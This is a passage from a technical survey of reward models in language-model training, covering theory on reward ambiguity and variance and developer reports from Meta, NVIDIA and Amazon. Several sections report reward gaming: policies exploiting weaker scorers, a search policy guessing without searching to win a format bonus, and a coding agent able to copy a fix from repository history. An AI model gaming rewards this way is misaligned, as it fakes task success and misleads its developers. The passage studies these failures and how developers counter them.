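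The levels were still far from accurate. About nine-tenths of the gap between selecting by raw score and the best possible selection came from selecting too many or too few answers from each prompt, and only about a tenth came from misordering answers to the same prompt. Some of that gap is probably noise in the ratings, since only one person rated each answer. Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly to HelpSteer2, a later dataset. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers on one half of the prompts kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2.

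A training experiment separated the two skills more directly. For a group of answers to one prompt, the ordinary squared error between scores and human ratings splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2},$$

where $e_j$ is the score minus the rating for answer $j$, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors. The first part measures how well the model spaces the answers to one prompt. The second measures whether it gets the prompt's average level right, which is the part that preference pairs leave free. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one set of models with both parts and another with only the first, using the same 5,239 prompts and five random seeds.

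At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without the second part ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average. Someone choosing between the models by pairwise accuracy would therefore have picked the worse one for filtering. It is less clear how much this affects a model trained on the filtered data, because a preliminary fine-tuning test found no difference between data selected by raw scores and data selected after subtracting prompt means.

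### Which ambiguities are harmless

The constant is one case of a more general problem called partial identifiability, in which several reward functions explain the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out when this matters for tasks with many steps. Their reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the current state, the action and the state that follows. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function would produce and $g(R)$ for the result a developer wants from it. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

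$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In words, any two reward functions that produce the same data must also lead to the same result. Models 1 and 2 in the table, which produce the same preference probabilities, meet this condition when $g$ is the choice of the best answer to each question, but not when $g$ is the set of answers that passes a filter.

For tasks with many steps, the counterpart of the per-prompt constant is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole sequence the intermediate terms cancel, and the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This change is the same for every sequence from that start, so the best policy stays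 the same.

Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between sequences with different starting states, which leave only one constant undetermined, shared by all starting states. In a language model, the prompt is the starting state. The ambiguity between prompts therefore comes from comparing only answers to the same prompt, not from preference data as such.

Comparisons can also leave the size of the reward gaps between answers uncertain. If people always chose the better answer, we could learn only the order of the answers from their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes choose the worse answer, and we can calculate the gap from how often they do so. For example, a 73% preference implies a reward difference of 1. Noisy choices are therefore more informative than perfect ones, but only if people's errors follow the model.

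Best-of-n only needs the reward model to rank answers correctly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the differences between rewards, as does any task that involves chance. For example, suppose a policy must choose between a certain reward of 2 and a coin flip between 0 and 3. The certain reward is better, but if the 3 were 30, the coin flip would be better, even though the order of the three outcomes would be the same.

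Most of the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues catalogue are harmless when the reward is used to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Using the reward in a different environment is riskier. This qualifies a view that Stuart Russell, who also worked on the newer result, stated with Andrew Ng in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from an expert's behavior). They wrote that the field of reinforcement learning is based on the presupposition that the reward function, more than the policy, is the succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task.

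Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and each has a true reward of 1. A learned reward of 11 for the first outcome and −9 for the second has the same average, so an expert who maximises expected reward would behave identically under the true and learned rewards. In a new environment where the first outcome occurs 90% of the time, the action's expected learned reward is 9. If the first outcome occurs 10% of the time, it is −7, although the expected true reward is 1 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can fit the original data perfectly and still give an action any expected value in a new environment where its outcome probabilities differ from the old ones.

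This theorem covers rewards learned from an expert's policy. It does not cover rewards learned from comparisons between whole sequences, because the person judging the sequences sees which outcome occurred and can value each one separately. But comparisons give no information about outcomes that never occur in the original environment. For a language model's reward model, the closest equivalent is an answer unlike any in the training pairs, whose score depends on how the network generalises. Ng and Russell's view may well hold for the true reward, but a developer has only a learned reward, which the data only partly determine.

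### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. They define accuracy as the probability that the reward model puts a random pair of answers in the same order as the true reward $r_G$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_x(r) = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big].$$

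Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a given policy $\pi$ tends to produce:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance also depends on the distances between them. Variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another.

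The example policy from the previous section gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose their true values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A reward model that outputs these values has perfect accuracy and a variance of 1. A model that scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 is just as accurate, but its variance is 0.0001.

The effect on training is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

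$$\pi(y)\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big).$$

If all the likely answers score close to the mean, none of the logits moves much. In the example, the first model initially raises the policy's true average at a rate of 0.24 per unit of training time, and the second at 0.0024.

Theorem 1 extends this idea to ordinary language models, which generate text one token at a time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time training takes to raise the expected value of any chosen reward, including the true one, by $\gamma$. Then

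$$t_\gamma \ge C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average runs over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and so are the higher derivatives that could make it grow quickly.

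The theorem gives a minimum training time, so it doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* proves a bound in the other direction for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, showing that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance. But that improvement is in the learned score, which may not match true quality.

Multiplying every score by 100 would raise the variance by a factor of 10,000 without adding information. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on the same scale before comparing them. They also warn that multiplying the scores magnifies the noise in estimated gradients, and doing so didn't change their findings in preliminary experiments. GRPO rescales the scores on each prompt, so it would cancel the shrinkage in the small example. Theorem 1 describes the standard objective, which doesn't include this rescaling.

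### Good for selection, bad for training

Theorem 2 states that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and a very inaccurate one that makes it fast. The accurate model puts all the answers in the right order but squeezes their scores into a tiny interval. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer, $y^\gamma$, and low scores in the wrong order to everything else. Its accuracy is at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, or 0.2% with 1,000 answers. With that model, training takes time of order

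$$t_\gamma = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^\gamma \mid x)}\right),$$

so it is fast only if the starting policy already produces the good answer reasonably often. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. It therefore does not imply that accurate reward models are bad for training, only that good and bad ones exist at nearly every level.

By Theorem 3, which of two reward models is better for training can depend on the policy being trained. One model gives a score of 1 to a good answer $y_1$ and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for a different good answer, $y_2$. A policy that often produces $y_1$ and almost never produces $y_2$ learns quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The order reverses for a policy that often produces $y_2$ and almost never produces $y_1$. All the policies start with the same true reward, so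 the difference isn't due to one starting out better.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, for every policy and every n. Such a model ranks the n candidates in their true order, so best-of-n returns the best one. The model with scores from 0 to 0.03 is therefore optimal for best-of-n, even though it is nearly useless for training with the basic algorithm.

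The proof requires perfect accuracy. Among imperfect models, which answers a model misranks also matters. Suppose one model swaps the scores of A and B, the two worst answers in the example, and another swaps C and D, the two best. Each ranks five of the six pairs correctly. With n = 16, the first gives an average true value of 2.81, the same as a perfect model to two decimal places, while the second gives 2.02.

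*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which a sampler favors candidates with higher rewards but does not always choose the highest. The best reward for this sampler differs slightly from the true one, and the difference grows with the temperature, which sets how random the sampler's choices are. The difference disappears as the temperature approaches zero, which is consistent with the result for best-of-n.

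The proofs of Theorems 2 and 3 assume tabular policies, in which learning about one answer has no effect on any other. Real networks generalise from one answer to similar ones, so they might escape a flat region faster or move in a wrong direction. All three theorems assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a few samples. Theorems 2 and 3 prove only that certain reward models exist, not how often developers produce them. Theorem 1 gives a minimum training time in abstract units, not in GPU-hours.

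### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory in practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated ArmoRM, a strong open reward model, as the true reward, because collecting human judgments of every policy would have been expensive. They used ArmoRM to relabel the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They trained reward models on 80% of the prompts and used the rest for reinforcement learning.

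They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. As the share of prompts with on-policy pairs fell from 100% to zero, reward variance fell from 0.63 to 0.31, and accuracy on the policy's own answers fell from 66% to 59%. Accuracy on the original UltraFeedback answers, which are off-policy, rose from 63% to 76%. They made a sixth model by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. This model had perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.11.

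After one epoch of training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with off-policy accuracy and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94. For roughly the first two epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the learned models than when training on the true reward, and could start to fall.

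These correlations cover only six reward models, and the sixth was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which partly explains why the correlations for accuracy are negative. Shrinking its scores on half of the prompts also nearly removed those prompts from training. The experiment shows that variance can outweigh accuracy, but not that it usually does. In four variations, with a smaller Pythia model and changes such as a different true reward, the correlation for variance alone was between 0.26 and 0.41. The correlation for the combined measure was higher in three of them, at 0.73 to 0.89, but only 0.29 in the fourth, where the five trained reward models all had similar variances.

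Policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy, an advantage that the gain after one epoch does not measure. A developer who wants to change the policy as little as possible may therefore prefer a more accurate reward model, even if it increases true reward more slowly.

### One reward model for every policy?

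Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models on six starting policies. The table gives the average gain in true reward and each model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of how accurately reward models rank answers.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
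| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smallest policies had a different best reward model, as Theorem 3 would suggest, although the lead on Pythia-1B was smaller than the variation between runs. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scored only 74.5 on RewardBench, but it lost its lead when the researchers switched the training algorithm from RLOO to GRPO. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score, came first on all three larger policies, so choosing by benchmark score would have worked well for them.

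High reward variance was not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance on all six policies, and its own score always rose the most during training. It never produced the largest gain in true reward, because it was the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own answers.

### Errors that help training and hurt selection

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some reward model errors can help training, again with simplified policies and exact gradients. Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives have little effect. Wrong scores for poor answers usually don't matter either, as long as they stay below the policy's initial average score. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up training if the policy gives that answer often.

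Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer (reward 0.5) with probability 0.5, an excellent one (reward 1) with probability 0.01, and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.26. By the formula for tabular policies, the logit of the mediocre answer rises at a rate of $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.26) = 0.12$, and that of the excellent answer at $0.01 \times (1 - 0.26) = 0.0074$. Training therefore favors the mediocre answer at first. Once the policy gives that answer nearly every time, the reward variance is small and progress stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long, so high variance at the start does not guarantee fast training throughout.

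If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the average score falls to 0.01. The logit of the mediocre answer then starts to fall, and that of the excellent answer rises at a rate of 0.0099, so the mistake steers training towards the best answer. The same mistake harms best-of-4 sampling, where it lowers the average true value of the selected answer from 0.49 to 0.28. The four draws include the excellent answer only about 4% of the time, and when they don't, mediocre and bad answers get the same score.

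Shang and colleagues used their theory to build versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to the errors most likely to harm training. These versions usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were sometimes still weak.

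## What developers report about their own pipelines

The best evidence of how developers use reward models comes from the technical reports that companies publish with their models, since proofs can establish what each use requires but not which uses developers choose. Each report is a case study of one pipeline by the people who built it, and it mostly covers the version they released.

### WebGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3

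OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, is an early case of using one reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web through a text-based browser. OpenAI first trained it to imitate people using the same browser, then trained the reward model on human comparisons of answers. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest imitation-trained model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning policy's answers to the same model's 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone.

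The WebGPT team suggested several reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. Drawing 64 answers uses much more computation per question, and each attempt can visit different websites, so the reward model can score the answers after seeing what each search found. Reinforcement learning also needs more tuning. The reward model may also have been less reliable on the answers that reinforcement learning produced, because most of its training comparisons came from imitation and best-of-n policies. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

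Meta tried to avoid such a mismatch when it trained the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023. It collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches, and its newest chat models wrote the answers for each batch. Meta reasoned that a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the training pairs. Meta trained five RLHF versions of the chat model and updated the reward models along the way. It used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning up to the fourth version, and after that ran PPO on top of the fine-tuned model.

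Meta used two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. It also used the safety model to select training data. Meta generated cautious answers by adding a safety instruction to risky prompts, and kept a cautious answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original answer.

Meta also used the latest reward models to choose among candidate versions of the policy, then had human raters check the major versions. To check for overoptimization, the team scored candidates with another reward model, trained on public preference data. They saw no divergence and suggested the regular updates may have helped prevent it. That is plausible, but Meta did not report a run without the updates.

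For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with DPO but kept a reward model to select training data. In each of six rounds of training, the newest policy typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one for fine-tuning. Meta also used reward scores to filter its training data, treating the top quarter as high quality. As a second filter, a Llama model graded the examples for qualities such as accuracy and tone. The two filters often disagreed, and Meta found the most good examples on an internal test set by accepting anything that either filter rated highly.

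### Nemotron-4 340B

In June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B as a base model, a chat model and a reward model. It had trained the reward model on about 10,000 human-annotated examples to predict ratings for five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

More than 98% of the data that NVIDIA used to turn the base model into the chat model was synthetic, and the reward model filtered the synthetic conversations and ranked answers to form preference pairs. NVIDIA first used an LLM judge for the ranking and later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of the hardest chat comparisons in RewardBench, compared with 54% for the judge. The final stage of training also used the reward scores, in a variant of DPO that accounts for how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. For mathematics problems with known solutions, NVIDIA instead labelled answers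 by checking them against the solutions.

NVIDIA published the reward model separately, so other developers could use it to filter their own data without adopting the chat model. NVIDIA's developers also had reason to reuse it, because they had few human labels and a reward model trained on those labels could score a far larger body of synthetic text.

### Nemotron 3 and its changing reward models

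NVIDIA's next model family, Nemotron 3, shows which parts of a reward model carry over from one project to another. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the first member, a 31.6-billion-parameter policy. NVIDIA built its generative reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open Chinese reasoning model more than seven times the size of the policy. The reward model reads a conversation and two candidate answers, and writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each answer. It then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

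NVIDIA trained this scorer with GRPO, the same algorithm it used for the policy. The scorer's own reward was

$$R = -10\, I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1} - G_{h1}| - |P_{h2} - G_{h2}| - |P_r - G_r|,$$

where each $P$ is a prediction and each $G$ the correct value, $h1$ and $h2$ refer to the helpfulness scores of the two answers, and $r$ refers to the ranking. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct scores are 4 and 2 and the correct ranking is 2. A scorer that predicts 4, 3 and 3 gets a reward of −2.

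Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this reward penalises a scorer that rates both answers a point too high, so the scores should be more comparable across prompts. The RLHF stage, which used GRPO, didn't require this comparability.

In that stage, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of the prompts that NVIDIA had used to train the scorer. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to judge every pair. An answer's base reward was its average score over its two comparisons.

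The policy's reasoning quickly grew longer during RLHF, although the reward model judged only the final answer. NVIDIA therefore adjusted the reward for length. Among the 16 answers to a prompt, the one with the shortest reasoning gained half a point relative to the one with the longest. NVIDIA treated the length of the final answer the same way. The policy was therefore learning from both the reward model's score and a rule that NVIDIA wrote by hand.

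In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained another chat model from the same base model as Nano. They used Nano's preference data, method of combining scores and length adjustments. Their scorer started from the same Qwen model and learned to produce the same kinds of scores. But they compared all 120 pairs of answers to each prompt, so a training step with 128 prompts took 15,360 comparisons, against 2,048 with Nano's circular method. Their description does not make clear whether they used the trained scorer that NVIDIA had released with Nano three months earlier or trained a new one.

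The record is clearer for Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model that NVIDIA also released in March 2026. *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), NVIDIA's description as copied by the hosting company FriendliAI, covers a reward model used to train Super. FriendliAI has a separate page for the one used for Nano. Both reward models started from the same Qwen model, but Super's had newer human preference data and could judge answers by written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide Super on subjects such as safety. NVIDIA therefore reused the recipe and the starting model for Super's reward model, but not Nano's trained reward model.

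For its 550-billion-parameter model, Ultra, NVIDIA also changed the model from which it trained the reward model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became larger and more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable than they were. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem but did not remove it. NVIDIA therefore trained a reward model from Ultra itself, after Ultra's supervised fine-tuning, and used more data. It released this reward model too, in June 2026, according to the copy of the model's description on FriendliAI (2026).

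During Ultra's training, NVIDIA tried to avoid retraining the scorer further. The chat stage had several rounds of RLHF, and after each one the developers looked for weaknesses on internal benchmarks and collected data to address them. They could direct the same scorer towards a new weakness by changing the written principles. This is much cheaper than Meta's weekly collection of human comparisons, but it probably solves a narrower problem. For example, developers can add a principle that penalises flattery, but the scorer may still miss forms of flattery that were not in its training data.

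The scorer changed again in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a new variant of Ultra's reward model, trained with a penalty for long reasoning so that it could score answers faster. NVIDIA also replaced the circular comparisons by comparing every answer with the same fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B-it. This removes a source of luck, because a mediocre answer could benefit from having two poor neighbours under the circular method. NVIDIA also averaged the scores on separate criteria to get the reward, whereas Ultra's RLHF had used a single overall score.

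### Using a trained policy as the next training signal

The later Nemotron models also learn from their reward models indirectly. NVIDIA first uses RLHF to train a specialist chat model, called a teacher. The main model, called the student, then writes its own answers, and the teacher gives a probability for every token in them. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rates it as more probable than the student does, and less likely in the opposite case. For a token $y_t$ that follows the context $s_t$, the signal is

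$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The student gets a signal for every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

Yang and colleagues used Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult, open-ended requests, to compare this method with direct RLHF from the same starting checkpoint. In 160 steps, RLHF raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 80.7 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.2. Learning from teachers reached 85.5 and 71.0 in 52 steps. The comparison somewhat favors learning from teachers, because the 52 steps exclude the teachers' own training, and one of the teachers was itself a product of RLHF.

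Still, the result suggests that reward models are not the only reusable models. The RLHF-trained teacher is a policy, but it can assess another model's text and help train that model. It does this by comparing probabilities, which may not reflect quality. Yang and colleagues chose teachers with the same starting point and vocabulary as the student, partly because this makes the teachers' probabilities a better guide to the student's text.

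### Rufus-Air and a borrowed reward model

For Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe, the developers trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. For the final stage, RLHF, they used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, rather than training their own. They used it to examine possible datasets, supply the training reward and track progress on held-out prompts.

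The developers considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They removed empty and otherwise broken examples, then scored the chosen and rejected answers in each dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs after cleaning | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
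| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

Arena has the highest average score and HelpSteer3 has the largest score gaps between answers, but the developers chose HH-RLHF, which ranks last on both measures, based on trial training runs. They warn against ranking the datasets by average score because Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero. When they trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They concluded that the reward model had trouble judging the policy's answers to those more complex prompts, even though it had given the dataset's existing answers widely different scores.

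Training on the uncleaned HH-RLHF prompts made the trained model worse at coding and following instructions, so the developers used only the 75,815 prompts left after cleaning. They discarded the human labels and the original answers. They used the reward model's scores to describe the data, but not to filter it or decide which dataset to use.

The RLHF stage had the following results on Arena-Hard v2, where Claude Sonnet 4 judged each answer against one from an older GPT-4 model.

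| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts, win rate | 83.06% | 89.05% |
| Creative writing, win rate | 38.56% | 52.97% |

Scores for other abilities barely changed. The score on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, rose from 80.0 to 80.7, while scores fell by 1.25 points on one set of competition mathematics problems and did not change on another. The gains on Arena-Hard are more convincing than a rise in the reward itself would be, because the judge was not the reward model used for training. The evaluation is only partly independent, however, because the developers tracked the reward during training on prompts from the same benchmark. On creative writing, the final model still trailed the official chat version of GLM-4.5-Air, which won 60.3%. The developers say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

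The length penalty in this stage lowered an overlong answer's score only if the raw score was positive, so its effect depended on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Raising every score on a prompt by the same amount makes no difference to GRPO by itself, but here it could have made the penalty apply to more answers. The original answers in HH-RLHF scored below zero on average. Unless the policy's own answers scored much higher, the penalty would have left many of their scores unchanged.

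### Tasks that moved to verifiers and rubrics

Only one of the seven reinforcement-learning stages in *Rufus-Air* was RLHF. For mathematics, the developers compared final answers with known solutions. For coding, they ran up to 50 tests per problem and gave a reward of 1 only if the code passed them all. For agents that use software tools, a program checked whether the agent had left the database in the right state.

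The developers put the RLHF stage last because they expected policies to exploit a learned reward more readily than a test, and this order limited how long the policy trained on the learned reward. The instruction-following stage came much earlier, although it relied partly on an LLM judge, because the policy was already close to the desired behavior and had less opportunity to exploit the judge.

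For instruction-following, each prompt came with a rubric, a list of requirements. Python functions checked requirements such as the number of paragraphs, and an LLM judged those that no program could check. The policy received a reward only if its answer met every requirement. When the developers added optional items, with about ten items per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that covered as many items as possible. The answers became shorter when the rubric contained only the necessary requirements. A rubric can therefore create the same bias towards length that developers worry about in reward models.

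NVIDIA's pipelines divide the work similarly. Nano had one stage of training with verifiable rewards before RLHF and another after it, covering mathematics, code, multiple-choice science and structured data. To save computation, Yang and colleagues ran their instruction-following stage without a reward model, although the previous Nemotron-Cascade had used one there. They reasoned that the later RLHF stage could restore any lost conversational quality. Where they could not run the code, they instead used a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade proposed repairs.

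Verifiers also need protection. In one of the tasks for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an agent had to fix a bug in a code repository and pass hidden tests. The repository's later history could still contain the correct fix, which the agent could have copied for full reward, so NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked commands that might download it again.

Developers also reuse other kinds of graders. In the web search stage of *Rufus-Air*, the developers used the language model Qwen3-32B to judge whether answers matched a reference. They first used it to choose training questions, keeping those for which it marked one to three of the starting policy's eight answers correct. The same judge then supplied the reward during training, although it sometimes gave the same answer different grades. For the final evaluation, they switched to a stronger, independent judge.

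The search stage also had a bonus for putting the answer in the required format. The policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching, and the developers removed the bonus. They then required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. This rule ensures that a rewarded answer involved a search, but not that the answer depends on what the search found.

### What the records leave untested

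The table sets out how each developer used and updated its reward models. It leaves out LLM judges and verifiers.

| System | Reward model | Reported uses | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Trained on comparisons of its answers | Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | None reported during reinforcement learning |
| Llama 2 | Separate models for helpfulness and safety | Rejection sampling, PPO, data selection, evaluation | Repeated, with new comparisons every week |
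| Llama 3 | Trained on Meta's preference data | Rejection sampling, data filtering | New preference data over six rounds |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Trained to predict five ratings | Filtering, preference pairs, weighting in DPO variant | None reported |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Built from Qwen3-235B | RLHF | New for this model |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Same recipe as Nano | RLHF | Unclear whether new |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Built from Qwen3-235B | RLHF | New for this model |
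| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Built from Ultra | RLHF over several rounds | New for this model, then redirected with principles |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Variant of Ultra's scorer | RLHF | New variant |
| Rufus-Air | Public Skywork model | Data analysis, RLHF, tracking progress | None |

Reuse within one project is clearly common, and the Llama reports describe the widest range of uses. In its newer reports, NVIDIA uses the reward model mainly for RLHF, while verifiers and LLM judges select much of the data. But ten systems from four companies are not a representative sample. The companies with the strongest closed models publish much less about their training, and developers have little reason to document a reward model that failed.

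These records also cannot show whether reuse was a good decision. *Rufus-Air* improved on Arena-Hard after training with the Skywork model, but the developers did not report the same training with a different reward model, or with one updated on the policy's latest answers, so it is unclear how either would have compared. NVIDIA's account of policies exploiting smaller scorers is useful because the team observed it directly. But NVIDIA changed the policy, the data and parts of the training method at the same time as the reward model, so it is unclear how much of Ultra's improvement came from the larger scorer.

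Developers sometimes run controlled comparisons. *Rufus-Air* compares two training runs for its search stage, one with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation and one without. The division gives a lone success among 16 attempts an advantage of +3.75 whether its score beats the others by 1 point or by 0.1, so it can magnify a small grading error. The run without the division had a higher success rate on held-out questions at every matched check, ranging from 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the run with it. A similar pair of runs that differed only in the scorer would have tested the choice of reward model.

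*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports such a test on a small scale. The researchers trained policies with 4 billion parameters. The scorer was either an off-the-shelf language model of the same size or a version trained for scoring. They compared the policies using Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a single scale, and based the ratings on a separate "gold" standard. When the scorers answered without reasoning first, the trained scorer produced a peak policy rating of 961, against 476 for the off-the-shelf model.

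When the scorers reasoned before scoring, which one trained the better policy depended on when training stopped. The policy trained with the specialised scorer had the higher peak, 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf model. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from one scorer's training, the most accurate checkpoint was not necessarily the best for training a policy.

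## Benchmarks and audits that test reward models on their own

Judging a reward model by training a policy against it and then testing the policy is slow and takes a lot of compute. The result also depends on the starting policy and the training algorithm, so a bad policy doesn't always mean a bad reward model. Researchers have therefore developed tests of the reward model alone. Most of these tests take existing answers and check whether the reward model gives the better one a higher score. They need little enough compute to rank dozens of reward models, but they cover only the answers in the test, and a policy may write very different ones after training.

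### Distance between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a trained policy can hide an error in the learned reward. A person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. A policy trained on this reward goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads the policy to C, the worst outcome.

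Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions directly in two steps. The first step removes potential shaping, the kind of change to a reward that never affects which policy is best. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it computes

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

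where $A$, $S$ and $S'$ are random actions and states and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If shaping adds 5 points to every step out of $s$, the first term rises by 5 and the term $-R(s,A,S')$ falls by 5, so the change cancels. The other two terms do the same for shaping at $s'$ and for constant shifts.

The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

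$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

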